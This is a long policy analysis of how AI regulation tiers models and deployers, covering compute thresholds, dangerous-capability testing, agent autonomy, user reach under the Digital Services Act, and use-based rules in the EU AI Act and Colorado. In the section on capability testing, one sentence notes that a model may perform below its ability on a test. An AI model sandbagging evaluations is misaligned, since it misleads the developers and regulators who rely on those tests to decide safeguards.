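Compute's main advantage is that a developer can estimate it before the model exists, because it books the chips and plans the training run in advance. The EU's recital 112, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires notice within two weeks of the developer learning that a model will meet the threshold. A regulator can then question the developer before the public has access. Compute is also hard to dispute, because it is a single number that chip records and cloud bills can back up. Similarly, under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must consider in its annual review of the definitions whether a firm can work out its position early and simply, and whether outsiders can check it.

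Its weakness is that it measures only an ingredient of capability, and developers have several ways of producing dangerous abilities with less of it.

One is *distillation*, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model writes 10 trillion tokens of training text for a model with 20 billion parameters. Training the small model takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Writing the text takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 8 × 10²⁴. The EU's recitals count computation spent on synthetic training data, but the total is still only 9.2 × 10²⁴, just under the threshold. The American definitions don't mention synthetic data. New York's original text covered some distilled models, as the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) describes, but the amended definition has no such clause.

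A model can also escape regulation when a second firm trains it further. All three states count a developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If one firm releases a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and another adds 2 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶. But the first firm stayed below the threshold, and California defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used", which for the second firm is only 2 × 10²⁵. On that reading, the model is over the threshold and neither firm is responsible for it. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, the bill would have covered anyone who used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations to fine-tune a model already over the main threshold.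 It would not have covered the second firm in this example.

The third way matters most to deployers. A model often gives better answers if it can work on a problem for longer, and that extra computation happens after training. A model that uses 50 billion parameters per token needs about 10¹⁴ operations to write a thousand tokens and 10¹⁷ to write a million. A deployer can often choose between a short answer and a long chain of reasoning, and can let the system use other software, so the deployer can make the system more capable after the legal count has ended.

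The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has also been falling, by about 13-fold a year. On one test of PhD-level science, the cost of scoring 75% fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. These figures are for running models, so they don't show that the training compute behind a given ability has fallen at the same rate. But a much slower fall would still undermine a fixed threshold. If the compute needed for an ability fell only threefold a year, a model equal to one that needs 10²⁶ operations today could be trained with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later, and none of the three states would cover it.

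A fixed threshold also catches more models over time. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that a handful of models now exceed 10²⁶ operations, with about 30 projected to do so by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Legislators could raise the threshold to keep the tier small, but that would exempt models with abilities that had seemed dangerous enough to regulate a few years earlier. If they instead lowered it to keep up with efficiency gains, it would catch many harmless models.

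How a capability threshold should change over time depends on whether the tier is meant for the most advanced models or for the dangerous ones. The two groups overlap less as technology advances, because a model that can help make a nerve agent doesn't become safer when a better model comes out, just as a forty-tonne lorry doesn't become safer when somebody builds a sixty-tonne one. California's yearly review is meant to keep the definition on models "at the frontier", although the legislature conceded in its findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need another law. The EU has more room to adjust. Under Recital 111 of the AI Act, the threshold should change as algorithms and hardware improve, and capability tests should supplement it. The Commission can make both changes without a new Act, whereas California's officials can only make recommendations,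 because legislators removed the Attorney General's power to make regulations on the subject.

That flexibility depends on having enough expert staff to use it. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) warned in February 2025 that efficiency gains, distillation and reinforcement learning were undermining the EU's compute threshold, and it described the Commission as under-resourced. Regulators can use compute effectively to identify early which developers to question, but it is a poor basis for concluding that the rest are safe.

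### Testing for dangerous abilities

Several AI laboratories have safety frameworks that call for testing models directly for dangerous abilities and tie the results to safeguards. The laboratory first describes a level of ability that would worry it, such as giving a person with basic scientific training serious help in making a known biological weapon. It then sets the model technical problems, asks experts to try to extract dangerous help, or compares how well people do a related but harmless task with and without the model. If the results show that the model has reached that level, or come too close to rule it out, the framework calls for specified safeguards, which may include software that blocks dangerous answers, tighter security for the model's parameters and limits on who can use it.

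In May 2025, for example, the AI developer Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because its tests could no longer clearly rule out that the model had reached such a level, though Anthropic hadn't established that the model was dangerous. The framework put the burden of uncertainty on the developer, much as the Dutch road rule puts it on the motorist.

Anthropic's framework now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for known weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November, Anthropic judged that a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), agreed but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability. A model may also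 perform below its ability on a test, so a low score is weaker evidence than a high one.

Capability tests are harder to write into law than a count of operations. Two competent laboratories can disagree about how much help is "serious", and the results arrive only when the model is nearly finished. The American states avoid the problem by letting each large developer define its own thresholds, publish them and follow them. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, John Bailey calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But New York and Illinois can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, which gives developers an incentive to promise less. Illinois's auditors won't correct this, because the Act requires them to assess compliance and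 internal controls, but not whether the developer set its thresholds in the right place.

### One model in two products

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model as two products, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. Because the two share a model, they have to be in the same tier if tiers are based on training compute, even though someone trying to break into a hospital's network will get much less help from Fable.

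One option is to set the tier by what the model can do without its safeguards. Safeguards can fail, the developer can quickly relax them, and a thief who copies the model's parameters can remove them. British law treats lorries similarly. Heavy lorries must have speed limiters, which reduce the energy of a crash, but their drivers still need a lorry licence.

The argument for assigning the tier to the system rather than the underlying model is that people encounter only the system. If safeguards made no difference to a firm's obligations, the law would give it no reason to add them. A deployer of Fable also has no access to the unguarded model, so a duty based on what that model could do would hold the deployer responsible for capabilities it cannot access.

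These arguments concern different parties, so a drafter can accept both. The developer can secure the model, test it without its safeguards and decide who gets which version, so its tier should depend on the model itself. The deployer's tier should depend on the system it receives and how it sets that system up, with credit only for safeguards that someone has tested. A biomedical institute with access to Mythos would then owe more care than a retailer using Fable. It might have to control which staff can log in and keep records of what they ask. This is close to H1, because the institute is in charge of the more dangerous system. The frontier laws currently don't require anything of either the institute or the retailer.

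### Regulating the firm instead of the model

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the law should grade the companies that build the most advanced AI. A developer keeps changing its models, and some of the worst risks come from what it does before release, such as using a new model in its own research or failing to protect it from theft. Regulators can learn little about these changes or risks from the number of operations in one training run. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest triggers for regulation such as a firm's yearly spending on AI research and development, which would also spare small firms and academics.

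The American laws already partly regulate the firm rather than the model. Training compute determines which firms they cover, but a safety framework describes how the firm behaves, and large developers have to tell the state about risks from using models internally. British haulage law similarly uses a vehicle's weight to determine which businesses have duties. A firm that runs goods vehicles over 3.5 tonnes generally needs an operator's licence, for which it has to show that it has enough money and can maintain its fleet.

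Revenue is a weak test of who belongs in the upper tier. A start-up with $5 billion from investors but no revenue yet could use 2 × 10²⁶ operations on a model and still owe only the lower tier's lighter duties. A test based on research spending would cover that start-up. Neither test would cover a small laboratory that cheaply built a narrow but dangerous biology model, so firm-based rules still need some test of the model as a backstop. Size is an even poorer guide for deployers. A supermarket chain may use AI only to write product descriptions, while a clinic with twelve staff uses it to decide which patients to see first.

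### Grading agents by their autonomy

Deployers have much more influence over autonomy. An AI *agent* is a system that plans and carries out a series of actions on someone's behalf, such as booking travel or managing stock, without constant supervision. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, proposes five levels for agents. The level depends on how broad the agent's tasks are, who decides when and how it acts, and what tools and websites it can reach. At the lowest level, an agent does narrow tasks under close control, and at the highest, it pursues open-ended goals with little human involvement.

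The brief proposes moving liability for an agent from the user to the developers as the user loses control, following the British rule for self-driving vehicles. Interface thinks strict liability might suit level 5, where even careful people may be unable to prevent harm. It also expects the levels to influence design, because a developer facing a higher standard at level 5 might prefer to sell an agent that asks for approval before spending money.

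The proposal is inconsistent about where responsibility shifts from users to developers. Its summary says the shift starts at level 3, while the main text treats users as in charge up to level 3 and moves responsibility at levels 4 and 5. There is also no reliable test for assigning the levels, as Interface acknowledges. It points out that Britain requires official authorisation for self-driving vehicles but has no equivalent for agents. A firm choosing an agent therefore has to do much of the checking that the state does for self-driving vehicles.

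The scheme would reverse H1 if it were applied mechanically to deployers. Suppose a landlord's AI agent drafts eviction notices and an employee approves each one. If the landlord removes the approval step, the agent becomes more autonomous and more dangerous, and the landlord has less control over any single notice. If less control meant less liability, the landlord would reduce its own liability by making the agent more dangerous. Interface recognises this problem and says users should still answer for choosing to deploy an agent and for how they oversee it.

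Deployers who choose to give an AI system more autonomy should owe a higher standard of care. Autonomy is easier to check than capability because the deployer's settings show which accounts the agent can use, how much it can spend and which actions need a person's approval. A landlord who switches off approvals should have to show why that was reasonable. Either side could use the developer's published restrictions on the model's use as evidence, as they can use the Highway Code after a collision.

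## Grading AI services by reach

The frontier laws base their duties on what goes into a model, and nearly all of those duties fall on its developer. A legislature could instead base duties on *reach*, the number of people a system or service affects. The EU already does this for large online services. Its rules are one of the few graded schemes aimed at deployers, because the duties fall on the firm that offers the service to the public.

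### Why numbers matter

Suppose two services run the same chatbot, which does serious harm once in every 10 million conversations, perhaps by telling somebody that two medicines are safe together when they aren't. If each user has 20 conversations a month, a service with 45 million users handles 900 million conversations and can expect 90 serious harms a month. One with 45,000 users can expect 0.09 a month, or about one a year.

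The risk to each user is the same on both services, at 1 in 500,000 a month, so people on the small service have an equal claim to careful treatment. But a precaution with a fixed cost does more good on the large service because it protects more people. Suppose a team of pharmacists could halve the number of harms by testing the chatbot, at a cost of £100,000 a month. On the large service, this would prevent 45 harms a month, at about £2,200 each. On the small one, it would prevent about one every two years, at £2.2 million each. If a serious harm costs its victim £100,000, the large firm would have to hire the pharmacists under Learned Hand's test, and the small one would not. Reach doesn't make this difference when a precaution's cost rises with use, as it would if a nurse read every answer.

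The sum doesn't account for one fault affecting many users at once. Road accidents mostly happen one at a time, but everyone on a chatbot service may be talking to the same model. Suppose an update makes the model wrong about a medicine that comes up in one conversation in 10,000. Each day, 3,000 people would get the wrong advice from the large service and three from the small one. An average of 90 harms a month could also mean 10,800 in a single month once every ten years, which hospitals and insurers would find much harder to handle. Some harms also depend on how many people are affected. If a chatbot gives the wrong polling date to 45 million people rather than 45, it could change who wins the election as well as wronging each of them.

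Spreading users over many small services helps only if those services fail separately. If a thousand firms with 45,000 users each all rent the same model, a fault in it can affect 45 million people. A law that counts each firm's users separately will still classify every one of those services as small.

### The upper tier of the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act covers online intermediaries, including social networks, marketplaces and search engines. It imposes some duties on all of them and more on "very large online platforms" and "very large online search engines". These services average at least 45 million monthly active users in the EU, about a tenth of its population.

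Anyone who views what a platform hosts is an active user, even if they never post or buy anything. On a search engine, an active user is someone who submits a query and sees results. Providers must publish their user figures every six months, averaged over the previous six. The European Commission uses these figures to decide whether to designate a service, though Article 33 of the Act, reproduced in legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*, also lets it rely on other information. It must end a designation once the service has spent an uninterrupted year below the threshold. The European Commission's (2026) list of services shows that it did this for Stripchat, a pornography site, in May 2025. Stripchat's extra duties stopped four months later.

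A designated service has four months to start meeting the extra duties. It must assess the "systemic" risks it creates and take steps to reduce them. These risks include illegal content and harm to children, mental health, fundamental rights, elections and public security. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) adds that the firm needs a new assessment before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The firm must also undergo an independent audit every year, publish a searchable record of its advertisements and give data to vetted researchers. The Commission can fine a firm that fails to meet these duties. In May 2026, two years after designating the marketplace Temu, it fined the firm €200 million for failing to assess the risks from illegal products.

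The number of users determines which services have to investigate their own risks, and the investigation is supposed to determine which precautions each service needs. This is a sensible use of a crude measure, because a very large encyclopedia and a very large pornography site are in the same tier but don't have to take the same precautions.

### ChatGPT's designation

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had about 120 million monthly users in the EU, well over twice the threshold, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*. But the Commission still had to decide what kind of service ChatGPT was. The 2022 Act has no category for chatbots. It defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites", which ChatGPT could not do when it launched. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA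 Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, recall arguing in 2023 that web access would bring ChatGPT within this definition. In its reports under the Act, OpenAI has treated ChatGPT as subject to the general duties of search engines since 2024.

Brandstätter's *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (2026) reported that OpenAI had published a new figure of about 159 million users in April 2026 and that the Commission was still assessing the service. On 31 August, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, based on a declared 159.1 million monthly users. Only Google Search, with 364 million, and Microsoft's Bing, with 119 million, were already in that category, and ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot in the upper tier. The Commission called it a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it answers people's prompts,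 including by searching the web. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen, quoted in Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026), justified the higher standard for the newly designated services as "in line with their large impact on our citizens and society". Her reasoning is close to that behind Rule H1, but uses reach instead of mass.

The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* allows four months from notification for compliance, until January 2027, so the extra duties had not begun in early December 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, gave an earlier deadline of the end of November. OpenAI does not appear to have challenged the designation in court.

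It is still unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The 159.1 million are users of its search function, and many conversations don't involve a web search. MLex reported that a cross-party group of EU lawmakers asked the Commission whether search and conversation are one service or two, and whether treating them separately would leave gaps in the law. A depressed teenager might talk to ChatGPT every night without it ever running a search. If the designation covers search alone, OpenAI would have to examine which websites ChatGPT cites but might not have to examine those conversations, even though children and mental health are both among the risks listed in the Act.

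Vermeulen and Lemoine see two ways a risk assessment could cover more of ChatGPT than its search function. The Act requires a firm to assess risks from its service and its "related systems", which could include the chat function. Even if it doesn't, they argue, the way OpenAI trains and designs the model affects the search answers, so an assessment of search has to examine the model too. They add that the Commission does not appear to have separated ChatGPT's functions, and compare this with Snapchat. But the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its private messaging, which suggests that one app can be partly inside the tier.

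The broader reading makes more sense. A user types into the same box whether or not ChatGPT searches, and the software often makes that choice. It would be odd if the firm had to assess a dangerous answer only when the model had looked something up. Still, the second argument for including chat covers only risks that the two functions share, and emotional attachment that builds over months of conversation may not be one of them. A drafter who wants to cover chatbots should name them in the law.

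### Which visitors count

The online fashion shop Zalando has already fought over a similar division. Zalando sells its own stock and also lets other sellers use its site. The Act covers only the second activity, because Zalando hosts other people's information only in that part of its business. Slaughter and May's *Zalando loses its challenge against DSA VLOP designation* summarises the company's argument that people who use the site only to buy from Zalando itself should not count. Zalando used the value of the other sellers' sales to estimate the relevant audience at about 30 million. The Commission had counted everybody, more than 83 million people.

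The EU's General Court dismissed the challenge in September 2025. *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) explains that the judges accepted the distinction between the two activities but rejected Zalando's way of counting. The count depends on whether people saw the other sellers' information, and sales are a poor guide to that because most people who look at an item don't buy it. When Zalando and another firm sold the same item, they shared a product page, and shoppers learned who the seller was only after choosing a size or a similar option. Zalando could not say which of its visitors had seen the other sellers' information, so the Commission was entitled to treat all of them as having seen it.

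In effect, the court applied a rebuttable presumption to the headcount. Zalando has appealed, and MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026) lists a reversed burden of proof among the appeal's six grounds. Retail Insight Network reports that Zalando also warns the court's approach could cover almost every online service, from media to supermarkets. The appeal could matter a good deal to Zalando, because the Commission's list now gives separate monthly user figures for its retail (74.5 million) and for other sellers' content (26.8 million). If the courts let the smaller figure stand alone, it is well below the threshold.

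The presumption would suit AI because the firm designs the pages and keeps the records. Suppose a law graded retailers by how many people receive their AI-written advice, and a retailer with 50 million visitors mixed that advice with text by its staff. If the retailer could not tell which visitors had seen the AI-written advice, the law could count all 50 million. The retailer would then have a reason to label the advice and log who saw it, which would also help customers who later had to prove what the AI system had told them.

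Amazon, whose store has a reported 181.3 million monthly users in the Union, challenged the threshold itself. In the General Court of the European Union's *Amazon EU Sàrl v Commission* (2025), it argued first that Article 33 is unlawful, citing several fundamental rights, including equality before the law and the freedom to conduct a business. The court dismissed the case in November 2025. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Amazon's action against the Commission's decision designating the platform Amazon Store* (2025), the judges accepted that the duties interfere with Amazon's freedom to run its business and may be expensive, but found the interference justified. They held that a tier for services with more than 45 million users is "neither arbitrary nor manifestly inappropriate", because such services can expose a great many people to illegal content. Amazon said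 it intended to appeal, AFP reported in *EU court confirms Amazon subject to bloc's digital rules* (2025).

The ruling helps anyone drafting a tier by reach, but it is weak evidence that 45 million is the right number. The court gave the legislature broad discretion and looked only for manifest errors. It might well have upheld a threshold of 20 million or 80 million on the same reasoning.

### Counting business users in the AI Act

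The AI Act also includes reach among the Annex XIII criteria that the Commission considers before it moves a general-purpose model into the systemic-risk tier by decision. When the EU's institutions agreed on the law in December 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that these criteria included having at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, and the number of registered end-users. Under the annex, a model with that many business users is presumed to have a high impact on the EU's internal market because of its reach, but the Commission must still weigh the other criteria before moving the model into the tier.

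Counting a model's business users captures reach that is spread across many small firms. If 10,000 businesses each use the same model to serve 4,500 people, none of them is large, but together they reach 45 million. Only the developer can see that total or fix the model, so it makes sense for the developer to bear the extra duties.

The number of registered business users is a rough measure of how many people a model reaches. A bakery that writes captions with the model and a hospital group that summarises patient records with it each count as one business user. The measure also works badly for models that anyone can download, because people can run a copy on their own computers without registering with the developer.

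### What a count of users misses

User numbers are easier to establish than capability. A firm usually knows how many people log in, and advertisers and investors want the figure. A threshold tied to population also doesn't go out of date when chips improve, as a compute threshold does. But the figures in the Commission's list mostly come from the providers, and the Commission reserves the right to question their methods. Small differences in method matter for services near the threshold. LinkedIn reports 45.2 million logged-in users and 132.5 million visits by people who are not logged in, and one person can make many visits.

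Grading services by reach also delays the duties. Suppose a new chatbot gains 15 million users a month. It reaches the threshold of 45 million in its third month, but its six-month average doesn't pass that figure until the sixth, when it has 90 million users. The firm must then publish the average, the Commission must act on it, and the firm gets four months to comply. For ChatGPT, the extra duties will start about 15 months after OpenAI reported 120 million users. By then many people rely on the service, and changing its basic design is expensive. A law could require early testing based on training compute, then add audits and researcher access as the service grows.

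A more serious gap is that user thresholds can miss small deployers with dangerous systems. If the service with 45,000 users did serious harm once in every 10,000 conversations, it too would cause 90 harms a month, but a threshold in the millions would not cover it. The clinic that sorts urgent messages has far fewer users than that. Reach can justify extra duties for a large service, especially duties with a high fixed cost, but a low user count should not excuse a firm from ordinary care.

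The people an AI system affects may not be its users. Suppose 500 employers use the same screening software, and each receives 2,000 applications a year from different people. The software screens a million applicants a year but has 500 business users, far below the AI Act's threshold of 10,000. The applicants would not count under the Digital Services Act either, because the software is neither a platform nor a search engine. A better measure for deployers is the number of people the system makes or influences decisions about, which an employer can take from its own records.

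Finally, the count depends on where one service ends and another begins. The Commission designated WhatsApp in January 2026 based on the 51.7 million users of its Channels feature, which broadcasts posts to followers, and did not count use of its private messages. On the same day it opened an investigation into Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. It could do so because X was already in the upper tier, while ChatGPT, as a separate service, stayed outside for another seven months. This makes some sense, because X can offer a new chatbot to its 115 million users overnight. But a chatbot with a million users may face the Act's strictest duties if it is built into a social network and none of them if it is a separate app. And unless the law has a rule for adding services together, a firm that offers search and conversation in two apps, with 40 million users each, could keep both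 below the threshold.

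## Grading AI systems by use

A law can grade AI systems by *use*, the decision or activity that a system serves. A restaurant can use the same chatbot to draft its menus or to choose its waiters, and a law based on training compute or user numbers would treat both uses alike. Deployers largely control how they use a system. British road law already relies on use in places. Nobody needs a special licence to drive their own car to the shops, but carrying paying passengers in it generally requires licences for both the car and the driver.

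The European Union and Colorado have both written statutes that grade AI systems by use. The EU has postponed its main duties on deployers until December 2027, and Colorado repealed its first statute before it took effect. For now, anyone judging these schemes has to rely mostly on their wording.

### Banned and high-risk uses in the AI Act

The AI Act bans some uses outright. Since February 2025, for example, employers may not use AI to infer workers' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, added two bans that apply from 2 December 2026. One covers systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and the other child sexual abuse material.

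Under the new bans, a deployer's duty depends on how it uses a system, while the duty of a provider, a firm that develops a system or sells it under its own name, depends partly on what the system can do. A provider may not sell a system intended for such material, or one that foreseeably produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to produce such material.

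The high-risk tier sits below the bans, and a system can enter it in two ways. Under Annex I, a system is high-risk if it is a product such as a medical device or lift, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside safety assessment. The second route is through Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration, and the courts and elections. The annex lists particular uses within each area, such as filtering job applications, rather than covering the whole area.

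A system's place on the list depends on its *intended purpose*. The marked-up Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines this as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. A vendor that advertises its software for ranking applicants therefore can't avoid the tier by leaving ranking out of the manual.

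### The exemption for low-risk systems

A system on the Annex III list can still escape the high-risk tier if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 6(3), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 6*, gives four grounds, and a system needs only one. In hiring, they might work like this:

- The system does a narrow procedural task, such as copying dates and job titles from CVs into a table.
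- It improves work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a manager's interview notes.
- It looks for patterns in past decisions, such as a manager marking more harshly than before, and does not replace or influence the manager's assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment, perhaps by translating applicants' certificates.

None of these grounds applies to a system that profiles people, which means automatically evaluating personal characteristics such as their health, finances or performance at work. Software that ranks applicants by how well they are likely to do the job is therefore always high-risk. This override is important because many of the most harmful uses involve scoring people. It offers less protection against software that influences a decision without scoring anyone. For example, if the CV table leaves out unpaid work, a parent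 returning to employment may look less experienced than they are.

The provider decides for itself whether an exemption applies, a process the law firm Freshfields describes as self-declaration. The provider must document its reasoning before selling the system, give the document to national authorities if they ask, and register the system in an EU database.

The Commission had proposed abolishing this registration duty, but the Omnibus kept it and shortened the form. Under the European Commission's current *Annex VIII*, the provider must still name the system, describe its intended purpose and say which ground for exemption it relies on. It no longer has to list the countries where the system is available or summarise why the exemption applies, both of which appear in the older text in Statewatch's *Annex II*. Cutting the summary saves very little work, since the provider must write the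 full assessment anyway. But a rejected applicant or a journalist who finds the entry will now see only which ground the provider claims, such as a "narrow procedural task", and not why it applies.

The Commission was due to publish its guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026. It published drafts on 19 May, which include examples of systems that are high-risk and systems that are not, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026).

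### What a deployer has to do

Under Article 26, set out in full in the European Commission's *Article 26*, an employer that uses a high-risk system to rank applicants must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. If the employer controls the input data, it must ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the system. If it has reason to think that the system poses a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities. Breaking these rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

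These duties would make negligence easier to prove, because an applicant would know that the employer had used AI and there would be logs to examine. But an employer hiring two people a year has nearly the same duties as one that screens a million applicants. And because much of Article 26 refers to the provider's instructions, a provider can shift work onto its customers by telling them to check every ranking by hand.

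A deployer outside the high-risk tier has much lighter duties. Article 4 applies to every deployer, but it concerns only staff training. It originally required deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. The Omnibus weakened this, so deployers need only take measures to support their staff's understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level. Deployers of some systems also have transparency duties, such as labelling deepfakes. The Act does not impose a general duty of care on deployers.

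A deployer can also become a provider, with all of a provider's duties. Under Article 25, quoted in activeMind.legal's *Article 25*, this happens if the deployer puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. Those duties include managing the system's risks, writing its technical documentation and carrying out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements.

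This stops a firm from buying a cheap general system, using it for something dangerous and leaving nobody with the provider's duties. But the new provider may know very little about how the system works. The Omnibus therefore requires the original provider to hand over documents, explain known failures and give technical access for testing, and authorities can fine it for refusing. The original provider owes none of this help if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot developer can put that restriction in its terms of use, and a deployer that ignores it has to meet the provider's duties without the developer's help.

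### The EU's new timetable

The Omnibus postponed the rules for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in Annex I products to 2 August 2028, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that the Commission had wanted the dates to depend on when the standards and guidance arrived, but legislators preferred fixed dates. The duty to register exempted systems most likely starts in December 2027 too, because the paragraph that triggers it was postponed, even though the article on registration wasn't.

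The high-risk rules will apply to systems already on the market before these dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards, whereas Rule H1 makes no exception for old lorries. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A vendor that sells its first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same design for years, and private employers can use it without any duties under Article 26, because the exception covers deployers as well as providers. If the vendor then discovers that the tool marks people down for career breaks, fixing the fault might require a significant redesign. That would make all the high-risk rules apply, so the vendor has a reason to leave the fault in place.

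### Colorado's duty of care

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, was the first comprehensive state law on high-risk AI, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* (2026). It covered AI that made, or was a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about matters such as education, jobs, loans, housing or health care. The law required developers and deployers of such AI to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful discrimination arising from the use of AI.

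In form, this came closer to H1 than anything in the AI Act, but it covered only discrimination. A tool that mixed up applicants' scores at random could keep good candidates from being hired without any breach. Only the attorney general could enforce the duty. Unlike the Dutch road rule, which makes a presumption against the motorist, Colorado's law presumed that a firm had taken reasonable care if it complied with the law's specific requirements, unless the attorney general proved otherwise.

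For most deployers, those requirements included a risk-management programme and a yearly impact assessment. Businesses objected to both, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). When Polis signed the bill, he worried that complicated compliance rules would deter technology firms, and he complained that the law regulated results regardless of intent. The second complaint is weak because a duty of care concerns carelessness, not intent. The first is stronger for small firms, although the Act exempted many deployers with fewer than 50 employees from the programme and the assessments.

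In August 2025, legislators delayed the Act's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026. The AI company xAI then challenged the Act in federal court, which temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). The attorney general, Phil Weiser, confirmed that he would not enforce it that summer. A federal executive order against state AI laws had also complicated matters, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026). Legislators passed a replacement on 9 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May.

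### What replaced it

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision, and the attorney general may adopt rules to clarify that phrase. The deployer must tell people beforehand that it uses such technology. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the decision and the technology's part in it. The bill contains no duty of reasonable care, either general or limited to discrimination.

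| | 2024 Act | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care | Required, against discrimination | Not required |
| Risk programme and yearly impact assessment | Required of most deployers | Not required |
| Notice and correction of personal data | Required | Required |
| Human review of an adverse decision | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Contracts that shift liability for a firm's own discrimination | No rule | Generally void |
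| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem (until 2030) |

The 2024 Act already included notice, correction and human review, but the new law is more exact about human review. The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the decision, must look at the underlying evidence and must not simply defer to the system. The ban on shifting liability is new. A vendor can no longer make an employer pay for the vendor's own discrimination, at least where the employer used the tool as the vendor intended. Holland & Knight (2026) advised firms to review their AI contracts immediately.

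SB 26-189 preserves claims under existing discrimination, consumer protection and product liability law, and states that using automated technology is no excuse for breaking those laws. In a discrimination case, the court divides fault between developer and deployer. A developer is not liable under this provision if the deployer used the system in a way the developer never intended, marketed or configured it for. Complying with SB 26-189 is not a defence either, so a firm that sends every notice on time can still be found liable.

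The notices help people who want to bring such a case, because rejected applicants learn from them that software played a part. But discrimination is usually a pattern across many decisions, and each applicant sees only one. If a tool rejects 60% of men and 75% of women, no woman can detect the difference from her own rejection letter. An impact assessment comparing thousands of results might have found the gap before she applied, so losing the assessment matters more than losing the words "reasonable care".

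The new law also has large exceptions. It covers health care but exempts most Colorado clinics and hospitals from nearly all of its rules, except when they are hiring or deciding who gets financial help. A clinic whose AI sorts patients' messages only has to give a general notice that it uses advanced technologies. Insurers covered by a separate state law on algorithms already count as complying.

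The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. xAI's suit was still pending in May 2026, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned that the suit could delay the start. Private parties cannot sue under the new act itself, so enforcement depends largely on the attorney general's office. Legislators gave the office $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need another 0.4 of a full-time employee.

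### Strengths and weaknesses of use as a measure

Suppose a firm's staff give an AI assistant 10,000 tasks a month, and 20 of them involve choosing between job applicants. Tiers based on the model's capability would treat all 10,000 alike, whereas tiers based on use can require logs and a trained reviewer for only those 20. Grading by use also covers small, old or simple systems that compute thresholds miss but that can still cause someone to lose out on a job.

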